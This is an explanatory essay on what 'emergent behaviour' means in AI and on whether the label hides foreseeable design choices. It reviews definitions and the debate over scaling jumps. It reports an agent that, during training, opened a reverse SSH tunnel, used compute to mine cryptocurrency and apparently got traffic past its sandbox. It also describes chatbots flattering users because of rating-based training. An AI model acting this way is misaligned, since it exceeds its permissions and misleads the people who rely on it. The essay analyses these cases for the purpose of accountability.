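# "Emergent behaviour" as an explanation for AI harms: when it names a real phenomenon and when it hides design decisions

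## What people mean by emergent behaviour in an AI system

People call an AI system's behaviour emergent when they think nobody built it in. Researchers use the term for skills, such as a language model's ability to add three-digit numbers. Companies and commentators also use it to explain harms after the fact, such as when a chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision or a software agent breaks into a computer unrelated to its task. Sometimes this explanation is true and informative because no one could have predicted the behaviour. At other times the behaviour followed, predictably enough, from what people had chosen to reward, permit or release. People can use the term in both situations because it has at least four meanings, and good evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

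### How developers build a language model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In *pretraining*, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the function, and an algorithm compares each next-word prediction with the word that actually follows. After every batch of predictions, the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Engineers choose the text, the size of the model, the prediction task and when to stop, but they don't choose the value of any individual parameter.

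A newly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. The developer therefore trains it further on a smaller collection of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, in a step called *fine-tuning*. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. All of these are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what the developer wants, and when the two differ, training still makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

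Two more layers can be added without changing the parameters. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction in ordinary language that a company places before every conversation. A developer can also turn the model into an *agent* by connecting it to tools. The model's output then triggers a program, a web search or an email, the result comes back as new input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. What an agent can reach depends on its permissions. Finally, somebody has to put the system into use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), treats that decision as separate from building the model.

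If a bank's conventional software refuses a payment, an investigator can look for the line of code that contains the rule. Saying that nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line means only that there is no such line for behaviours like flattery or correct French grammar. But people did write the system prompt, the scoring rule and the list of permissions, and an investigator can read those.

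### Where the word comes from

In their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) write that the philosopher George Henry Lewes coined the term in 1877. It was first used in debates about evolution. The physicist Philip Anderson (1991) explains in *Is Complexity Physics?* that in those debates it meant properties that do not already exist in the material they arise from, such as life and consciousness.

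The modern idea of emergence owes most to Anderson's earlier essay, *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that ordinary matter obeys a few known laws but denied that anyone could work out the rest from those laws. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear". His best example was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. For thirty years, physicists had every law they needed but could not explain it. But he also granted that people in the mid-nineteenth century could work out the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. So even in the founding text, new properties at higher levels only sometimes baffle experts.

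The Stanford report made emergence central to the discussion of *foundation models*, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues use the term to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they describe the whole history of AI as a move in this direction. With machine learning, the method of doing a task emerged from examples. With deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, the features that the method relies on emerged too. With foundation models, whole functions began to emerge.

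Two months later, Steinhardt (2021) objected in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that this definition better described a self-organising system, and preferred to speak of emergence when a change in some quantity produces a qualitative change in behaviour. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took up that idea, traced it to Anderson, and narrowed it: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Three of them (Rishi Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang) had also co-written the Stanford report. Within about a year, overlapping groups of researchers had published two definitions, neither of which implies the other. For example, small models spell correctly although nobody wrote the spelling rules, so their spelling is emergent under the Stanford definition but not under the one from Wei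 and colleagues.

### Four senses of "emergent"

In the Stanford sense of emergence, a behaviour is **unprogrammed** when no person wrote it down as a rule. A child who grows up in Glasgow speaks with a Glasgow accent, though no parent ever explained how to pronounce the vowels. ChatGPT could produce chess moves that looked plausible but were often illegal. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of loose claims about language models, find nothing mysterious in that, since the web is full of chess transcripts. Almost everything a trained model does is unprogrammed, including its correct answers, so the term hardly distinguishes one behaviour from another.

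A behaviour is **collective** when a group of interacting parts has it but no single part does. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, gives the example of water, which is wet although a single water molecule is not. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) treats this as the original sense of emergence, in which order across a whole system grows out of local interactions without outside coordination. In AI the clearest cases involve groups of agents. Berti and colleagues describe populations of language-model agents that spontaneously settle on shared conventions, which a minority of the agents can shift. Rogers and Luccioni are willing to stretch the sense to cover a single model, with its billions of parameters, but they add that it would then apply equally to a simple network that sorts text by sentiment.

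Steinhardt illustrates the **abrupt** sense with ice, which changes little as the temperature rises and then melts. For language models, the rising quantity is size or computing power. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the scoring method.

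In the **unanticipated** sense, behaviour is emergent if people did not expect it. Surprise depends on what the observer knows. An owner who doesn't know that lilies are poisonous to cats will be astonished when their cat chews some and falls ill. The standard AI example is GPT-3's *in-context learning*, its ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. According to Bommasani and colleagues, this was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", a phrase that combines two senses of emergence and can lead readers to treat them as one. Outside language models, the link between emergence and surprise is older. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that definitions often mention the observer's surprise, and describes a view on which the only way to learn what a system will do is to "press play and find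 out" (philosophers discuss a related idea as weak emergence).

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in language-model research. They point out that if emergence depends on what developers knew, a property can be emergent even though the developers trained the model for it, as long as they did not realise they had. If two companies built identical models from identical data, the same behaviour would then be emergent only at the company that never looked through its data.

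### How the senses come apart

Someone can consistently call a behaviour emergent and also predict it. For example, nobody wrote a rule telling chatbots to praise bad business plans, but researchers anticipated that they would flatter users, because people tend to give good ratings to answers that please them. Steinhardt made a similar forecast in 2021 about deception, a worse behaviour. He expected that as developers trained more models on human ratings, deception would become a more rewarding strategy for those models, and that greater capability would make it more feasible. He called this emergence, in an essay with emergent behaviour in its title, and told people to prepare for it.

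Collective, abrupt, unintended and surprising behaviour do not always occur together. A rush-hour traffic jam is collective but predictable, and ice melts abruptly at a well-known temperature. An abrupt change can also be intended. Wei and colleagues list instruction following after fine-tuning on instructions as an emergent ability, even though developers were deliberately trying to produce it. They do so because, in the experiments they cite, the technique harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A recommendation system that drifts towards angrier posts over several months could surprise its owners without any abrupt change. McKenzie reaches the same conclusion for science in general. He defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the parts do not have it, and observes that nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity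 is either necessary or sufficient for novelty.

### The complaint from complexity science

Some specialists in complex systems think machine-learning researchers should not use the word in most of these ways. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complain that the language-model literature applies "emergence" to surprising or sudden gains on tests, or to any capacity that developers did not explicitly train for. They think learning, inference and compression adequately describe most of these cases.

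In complexity science, by contrast, emergence requires a simpler, higher-level description of the system that uses far fewer variables and still predicts what the system does. A physicist describing a fluid molecule by molecule needs the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics can predict the fluid's behaviour using bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for the same reason. This definition doesn't require the behaviour to appear suddenly or to surprise anyone.

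The test is harder for trained systems to pass. In a crystal, simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out". A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because training draws structure from an already complex body of text and adjusts each component individually. An impressive behaviour may therefore be something that training put there, which they would hardly call emergent. Showing that it is emergent requires looking inside the network for a simpler mechanism. They find a possible case in OthelloGPT, a model that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and that formed an internal representation of the board. They hesitate even there, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the representation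 produces the model's moves.

This is a proposal about how to use the word, and other scientists set a lower standard, such as McKenzie's novelty. Krakauer and colleagues say that no single definition is generally accepted, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged from the start that people use the term informally and in many ways. A company spokesman who calls flattery emergent is therefore not misusing a settled technical term, but he does give his explanation some of the authority of physics. That is strange, because in complexity science, finding that a property is emergent makes it easier to predict and control, since a few high-level variables can replace millions of others. Anyone who could show that a harmful behaviour was emergent in this strict sense would have a compact theory of when it occurs.

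### Foreseeable outcomes, accepted tradeoffs and design decisions

Whether a harm was foreseeable is a separate question from whether it was emergent in any of the four senses. An outcome is **foreseeable** when a competent developer, with the knowledge available at the time, should have expected that kind of outcome, whether or not anyone did. The lily owner did not anticipate the poisoning, but a vet would have. The developer need not have predicted the exact sentence a chatbot would produce, only that the chatbot would tend to produce sentences like it.

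An **accepted tradeoff** is a harm that the people in charge expected and accepted for the sake of something else, such as usefulness, speed or engagement. A firm makes one when it cuts testing short to launch before a competitor, knowing that some faults will get through. A **design decision** is any human choice that shapes what a system does, including choices about its objective, data, reward, instructions, permissions, release and later monitoring. Choosing not to monitor it is also a design decision. A behaviour can be both unprogrammed and the result of a design decision, as when a developer rewards a system for winning approval and it learns to flatter.

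### Why listeners hear one sense as another

Discover's *The Coming Identity Crisis for AI*, a magazine report on the Stanford paper, moves from "unprogrammed" to "unpredictable" within two sentences. It describes the behaviour of these models as "emergent rather than designed", and continues: "So it is not always possible to know what these systems will do." The inference is partly right. Without a written rule, nobody can read the behaviour off in advance, and according to the Stanford paper, emergence creates substantial uncertainty about what a model can do and where it fails. But something nobody designed can still be predictable, as the Glasgow accent was, so this uncertainty is a reason to test the model and doesn't show that nobody could have known what it would do.

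People also assume that a speaker who mentions something has a reason for doing so. Nearly everything a language model does is unprogrammed, so a company that calls one harmful behaviour emergent would be telling its audience nothing if the word meant only "unprogrammed". The audience therefore charitably assumes a stronger meaning, that the company did not expect the behaviour. They can then easily conclude that no one could have expected it, which is a claim about foreseeability and needs evidence about what was common knowledge among developers at the time. They can reach this conclusion even if the company has said nothing false.

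"Emerge" is also an ordinary verb meaning "turn up", which adds to the confusion. When Wei and Bommasani ask in *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* whether new risks might emerge in future models along with new abilities, a reader cannot easily tell whether they mean the word in its technical sense. Critics of AI companies make a different mistake when they take "they trained it" to mean "they intended it". Training a model on ratings can produce flattery that its developers did not want, so proof that a behaviour came from training does not show whether anybody wanted or expected it.

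## Whether "it emerged" explains a harm

When asked why a chatbot did harm, its maker may answer that the behaviour was emergent. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that this does not explain the behaviour. A common definition calls behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Yudkowsky objects that, taken literally, this covers everything above the level of a single quark, one of the particles that make up protons. Calling a market crash emergent would then tell us only that it is not a quark, which does not help us understand the crash.

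His main complaint is that the word doesn't help anyone predict anything. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent expects the same behaviour from minds as before. They nevertheless feel better informed and may stop looking for an explanation, even though the phenomenon keeps "the same sacred impenetrability it had at the start".

Yudkowsky suggests two exercises for any sentence that contains "emergent". One is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. The other is to replace it with "magic" and see whether anyone would expect something different. Suppose a company announces that its assistant's habit of praising bad business plans is an emergent behaviour. Deleting "emergent" leaves only the claim that the habit is a behaviour, which customers already knew. They still don't know when it occurs, what causes it or whether it will come back.

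He accepts the verb when a specific model follows it. The claim that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime is informative because general relativity supplies the details. "The flattery emerged from training on user ratings, because users give higher ratings to answers that please them" is acceptable for the same reason. Engineers can test this explanation by giving the ratings more weight, which should increase the flattery if the explanation is true.

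### What the replies rescue

Many readers thought he had gone too far. In *The Reality of Emergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, DragonGod (2017) argued that calling something emergent is a claim that evidence can refute. Anyone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain must also hold that no single neuron is conscious to any degree. Mass is not emergent in this sense, because elementary particles have it too. DragonGod compares the word to "recursive" in programming. A programmer who hears that an algorithm is recursive knows that it works by applying itself to other instances of the problem, but still has to read the code.

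A commenter called gjm replied to DragonGod that this sets the bar very low. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so weighing more than a kilogram would count as emergent, as would a computer's ability to run Windows. Another commenter, magfrump, who had built many computers from parts, was happy to accept the Windows example. A better processor doesn't help if it doesn't fit the socket, so a builder who knows that running Windows depends on how the parts interact will check that they fit together. Similarly, when several AI agents cause damage together, an investigator could treat the word "emergent" as a reason to read the messages between the agents as well as each agent's own record.

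In the comments under the original essay, a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism (the kind of magnetism found in iron) as perfect examples of emergence. The essay's author agreed, but said that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader answered that a piece of metal that doesn't superconduct is made of smaller pieces that don't either, so nothing new has appeared in the whole. That seems right about the absence of superconductivity, but less clearly right about ordinary electrical conduction, which a lone particle can't do.

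Other readers defended the word as a label for a class of explanations. Calling a traffic jam emergent means that it grew out of many drivers reacting to one another, which rules out a ten-car pile-up a mile ahead as the cause. This is the best case for the word, and it applies to AI. Suppose a shopping chatbot keeps steering people towards its owner's products. If that is emergent, then nobody wrote a line in the system prompt telling it to, and an investigator can check by reading the prompt. But a company that uses this defence has denied only that it wrote such an instruction. It may still have rewarded the chatbot for sales during training.

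It also matters who is using the word. Another commenter, philh, pointed out to DragonGod that one writer's careful definition does not show that other people use it that way.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Philosophers have a more exact definition, and it bears directly on testing. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts and a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is *weakly emergent* if someone could derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Many properties can be derived without simulation. For example, a bank can calculate what a deposit will be worth in thirty years with a single formula, without adding the interest one year at a time.

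His simplest illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all update together by the same rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies.

In a horizontal row of three living cells, each end cell has one living neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each have three living neighbours, so they come alive. The row is now vertical, and the next step makes it horizontal again. Because the pattern repeats every two steps, anyone who has worked through them can predict the grid after a million steps.

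The R pentomino also looks simple, with only five living cells. But it spreads irregularly across the grid, leaving debris and throwing off gliders, small shapes that travel away diagonally. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. Bedau reports that it settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Conway proved that Life patterns can form a working computer. No procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop, so no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

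This definition does not depend on surprise. The R pentomino's final size is weakly emergent even for people who already know it. People can also discover regularities in weakly emergent behaviour. They usually can't tell by inspection whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider, but running many random grids shows that most do, and the proportion gives a probability for the next grid. Similarly, Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of the Game of Life's overall behaviour predicted it easily once he had fitted them to simulation runs, while a model that worked upwards from the cells failed badly.

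Language-model developers are in much the same position. They can't predict how a chatbot will answer a suicidal user by inspecting its billions of parameters, but they can send it thousands of messages expressing suicidal thoughts and count the dangerous answers. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the word "emergent" fits language models because nobody can analytically derive the behaviour of the whole network from the simple arithmetic of each artificial neuron, even though engineers fully understand that arithmetic. If he is right, developers have to run a model to find out what it does, and it is much better to do that before release than after.

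The comparison with Life is limited because nothing enters Life's grid after the starting cells are set, while a chatbot keeps receiving messages from strangers. These messages belong to what Bedau calls the external conditions, and a tester has to guess them. So a developer could test carefully and still miss a harm that depends on a kind of conversation nobody on the team had imagined. That is a fair excuse when it is true, and the list of conversations the team tried is good evidence for or against it.

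It is also unclear how anyone could prove that a trained network has no shortcut. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in his notebook page *Emergent Properties* that people can never know that a property is unpredictable from the parts, only that they cannot predict it with their present abilities. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain thinks that the need for simulation is not enough. She also requires that the large-scale behaviour be compressible into a much shorter description, a condition close to the one that Krakauer and colleagues set.

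### Whose surprise counts

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and watch what they do, were already worried in the 1990s about loose use of the word "emergence". *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) observes that when a bank's accounting program misbehaves, the programmer reluctantly prepares to work overtime debugging it. When a society of simulated agents does something odd, researchers may write it up as emergent and never look for the cause.

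They proposed a test with three conditions, called design, observation and surprise. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components. An observer who fully knows that design describes the behaviour of the whole in different terms. The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. On a white square it paints the square black and turns right, and on a black square it paints the square white and turns left. Eventually it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends in one direction forever. The highway is just as astonishing when you know the rules, so the ant passes their test. Another example is a robot that follows walls. Its designer gave it two habits, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and called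 the wall-following emergent because neither habit specifies it. Ronald and colleagues reply that the robot fails the test, because anyone who knows about the two habits can readily work out that it will follow walls.

Only the surprise of an observer who knows the design counts in this test. A journalist, or a chief executive who has never asked what the training rewarded, may be amazed by the result, but their amazement is not evidence of emergence. The surprise must also last. Because people are easily surprised, the test depends on how hard the observer must work to connect the design with the behaviour. Simulated birds that flock by following three simple steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987. By 1999, the technique was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought one could say the birds no longer passed. By the same reasoning, a company might call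 its chatbot's flattery emergent if it were the first to find this behaviour, but not if it were the tenth.

They also suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from expectations would want to write down those expectations beforehand. For an AI company, this would mean writing a dated list, before launch, of the failures its staff expect.

Two of the three, Ronald and Sipper, later applied the test to neural networks. In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), they judge that a network that recognises handwriting passes, because even an observer who knows every connection strength cannot fully explain how it copes with new handwriting. If so, every language model passes too, and the test no longer separates one behaviour from another. The problem lies in what they count as the design. A flattering chatbot is baffling when described as a list of parameters, but about as mysterious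 as the wall-following robot when described as a system that a developer trained to win high ratings from users. Ronald and Sipper touch on this when they discuss robots shaped by an evolutionary algorithm. They note that the score that decides which robots survive usually refers to the overall behaviour the designer wants. An investigator who applies the test to an AI harm should therefore include the reward, the data, the instructions and the permissions in the description of the design before asking whether an informed observer would be surprised.

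Their conclusions about products are more useful than the diagnosis. They imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. It picks up 72% of the items in tests, and the engineer has no idea how. They call this "unsurprising surprise", since anyone who chooses such a method knows that it will produce things nobody can explain. They warn that surprises in the field can lead to product liability suits, and they want companies to review the testing stringently before signing off any design that uses emergent technology. Since they treat emergence as a reason for extra care before launch, "it emerged" is a poor excuse for a later harm.

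### Rewriting the claim

"The harm was emergent" is too vague to check, so the first job is to rewrite it. A usable version names the behaviour, the level at which the speaker is describing it, the sense of "emergent", the mechanism, and an observation that would show the claim to be wrong. For the assistant that praised bad business plans, it might read:

> The assistant praised business plans that experienced investors thought hopeless. Nobody instructed it to do this, and our staff did not expect it. We think training on user ratings caused it. If a copy trained without the ratings praises bad plans just as often, we are wrong about the cause. We are also wrong that our staff did not expect the problem if a report from before the launch describes it.

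The level of description is easy to leave out, but it affects where an investigator looks for the cause. "The model decided to flatter people" and "high-rated answers became more likely" can describe the same events, but the first directs attention to the model and the second to how its answers were rated. The sense of "emerged" matters too, since it can mean that nobody asked for the behaviour or that nobody expected it. The system prompt can show whether anyone instructed the assistant to praise bad plans, but not whether the staff expected it to.

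Often the company won't know the mechanism yet. It can admit that, and nobody will mistake "we don't know why" for an explanation.

### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source AI agent that an Alibaba team built for programming and similar work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report on building it, describes an incident during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

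The developers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or badly configured controls on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The developers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their own records and found that the traffic matched particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the most serious case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets someone outside get in. It had also used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No task prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The developers concluded that these events "emerged as *instrumental side effects* of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning.

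Rewritten in the form above, their claim looks like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developers report | What an investigator would check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent mined cryptocurrency and opened a tunnel to an outside address | Firewall records and the commands the agent ran |
| Level of description | Tool calls, running code and network traffic | Whether each alert matches a particular command |
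| Sense | Unprogrammed and unanticipated | The task prompts, and risk assessments from before the runs |
| Mechanism | A side effect of reinforcement learning | How often the model did this before reinforcement learning, on the same tasks |
| Refuting observation | None stated | For example, equally frequent mining before reinforcement learning |

The behaviour is fairly well supported. The first evidence came from a firewall that was independent of the research, and the developers considered more ordinary explanations before they blamed the agent. Their surprise is also believable, because a team that expected the agent to mine cryptocurrency would have looked at the agent first. They had some reason to keep the story quiet, although a story about a resourceful agent can also make a product look capable.

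An outsider has to take most of the rest on trust. In their account of the incident, the developers do not say how many episodes there were or estimate how much computing power the mining used, and they include no prompts or extracts from the logs. They say they analysed the logs statistically, but they present the resulting categories of risk there without the figures.

The mechanism is the weakest part of the explanation. The developers call the mining *instrumental*, meaning that it served as a means to some goal, but they also say that the tasks did not require it. If mining never helped the agent earn reward, it is hard to see why reinforcement learning would have encouraged it. If it did help, episodes with mining should have scored higher, which the developers could check. The model may also have picked up the habit earlier, from text and code about mining.

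Infected code is another possibility. The team drew training tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and an agent that runs a stranger's script can start a mining program hidden inside it. The developers clearly take this danger seriously, because they later planted malicious files in repositories to create safety training data. But they write that the logs showed the agent "proactively initiating" the tool calls that led to the traffic, which counts against this explanation. Only someone who can read the commands could tell whether the agent wrote the mining instructions itself or ran a file that already contained them.

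Even a complete account of the agent's behaviour would not explain how the traffic got out. Elsewhere, *Let It Flow* describes the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the agent works, as restricting each task's network access to limit the damage from "misbehaving or compromised agents". Yet the agent reached an outside address. Perhaps the restrictions were not switched on for those runs, or were too loose, or the agent found a way around them. The team's early suspicion of badly configured controls could still be correct, since a bad setting may have let through traffic that the agent started.

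The same description of the sandbox gives some reason to doubt the word "unanticipated". The restrictions suggest that someone on the team expected agents to misbehave in some way, even if nobody thought of cryptocurrency. But the team may have added the restrictions after the incident and then described the updated sandbox in the report. The sandbox software's change history would show whether the restrictions were there before the incident.

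## Abilities that appear as models grow, and how far they can be predicted

If an ability appears only in large models, a developer who has tested small ones may get no warning of it. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models, because those models lack it. Researchers have disputed ever since how often that is true. The answer affects accountability, because a developer who could not have forecast an ability has a better excuse for not guarding against it.

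### The jumps in the 2022 graphs

Wei and colleagues collected results from five families of language models. For each of eight tasks, they plotted the models' scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near the level of random guessing until compute reached some amount, then rose well above that level.

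The tasks included unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The size at which performance improved sharply also depended on the model family. On one set of arithmetic problems, it was 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

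One of the eight tasks shows that experts could misjudge what an ability required. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at full size. Its developers thought the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later got above-chance scores from PaLM, which had no such design change and differed from GPT-3 mainly in being larger, with 540 billion parameters.

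### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They write, in a passage Havlík quotes, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

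Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Model | Accuracy per token | Accuracy per whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Large | 0.98 | 0.82 |

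The step from the medium to the large model raises accuracy by only 8 percentage points per token but by 47 points per answer. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the general point that a score that behaves like *xⁿ* can seem to jump when researchers have tested only a few points along the curve. With thirty-token answers the jump is larger, from 4% right for the medium model to 55% for the large one. Short tests can hide the early progress completely. On a test of twenty questions with ten-token answers, the small model would score zero more than half the time.

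A similar calculation makes the three-digit addition results look much less dramatic. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If every answer has three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of its score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is thirteen times the size of the second, so it is fairer to compare the gains per doubling in size. These rise from about 6 percentage points to 19 for whole answers, but fall from about 19 to 13 for single digits. The calculation is crude, since many sums have four digits and carrying links one digit to the next, but it shows how steady improvement with size could have produced those scores.

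A sudden rise in a test score does not prove that anything sudden happened inside the model, but the change can still be sudden for the people who use it. For judging harm, an all-or-nothing score is therefore often the right one. Nobody would let a program fill in their tax return if it got 3% of returns right, but many people might at 82%. Similarly, an attacker's code with most of its characters right still doesn't open the system.

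Scoring only whole answers can make an ability seem more surprising than it was. A developer who recorded only those scores could sincerely report that the ability appeared without warning, even though accuracy per token would have shown it developing. What to measure during training is a design decision, so an investigator should ask which scores the developer kept.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. On six of their tasks, they found that smaller models were getting better at predicting the correct answer while their test scores stayed flat. They added that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply, and that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where a model does not have to get a long answer completely right. The critics, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025),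 acknowledged that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

The best evidence for such discontinuities comes from experiments that change the graph's horizontal axis as well as the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces model size on that axis with *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. Size had become a poor guide to ability. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark after training on more and better-filtered text.

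Researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, saved copies during training, and gave each copy twelve tests. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight tests, such as reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The four harder tests were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam set), and mathematical word problems in each language. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

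To address the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options. The turning point remained under both. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean a model has become better at the task.

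They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each. All stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, so a team with only those models would have had a flat line to extrapolate. A team that already knew the threshold would be much better off, because loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The team could use this pattern, known as a scaling law, to estimate when its next model's loss would reach 2.2. But that threshold applies to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so another company would have to find its own.

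### One training run is one draw

Developers usually train a large model once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

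At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. A graph of one seed across larger and larger models could therefore show a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The share of successful runs rose gradually even when the results for a single seed jumped. The one abrupt change came when the networks reached the minimum size for any run to succeed, but the typical run kept failing until they were larger still. The two groups remained visible when the experimenters switched to a continuous score.

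Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers ran a more realistic check on a published model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it to random values and retrained it 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the retraining data, the copies again fell into two groups, mostly because the failing copies hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. A model three times the size handled the same data reliably.

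These experiments are small, and nobody knows how far the result applies to the largest models. If it does, a continuous score will not smooth out every jump, and the size at which an ability first appears is partly luck. A company that defends itself by saying its previous model of the same size lacked an ability is citing a single run. A more careful forecast would estimate the probability that the next run will produce the ability.

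In their survey, Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist, including the split between runs. They also think that both sides have focused too much on test curves, and that nobody has checked whether a distinct mechanism formed inside the network for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. A more recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

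### That, which and when

The "it" in "Nobody could have predicted it" can refer to whether a larger model would have some new ability, which ability it would have, or when the ability would appear. People who agree about the graphs can still disagree about predictability if they have different predictions in mind.

The distinction between what developers can and cannot predict about a model goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), which calls the two a "paradoxical combination". A developer can predict a model's loss across a broad range of text, but not its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the predictable part drives rapid development, because useful capabilities keep appearing as models grow, while the unpredictable part makes it hard to anticipate what will happen after release. If so, it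 would be odd for a company to be astonished that a larger model had some new ability, because the expectation of new abilities was a reason for building it.

Predicting which ability will appear is harder, but developers have some clues. Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks current models fail are prime candidates for new abilities, and every model they looked at then failed dozens of tasks in one large collection of tests. Developers can also consider related skills. An engineer who makes a model better at finding faults in software can expect it to become better at finding faults that an attacker could use.

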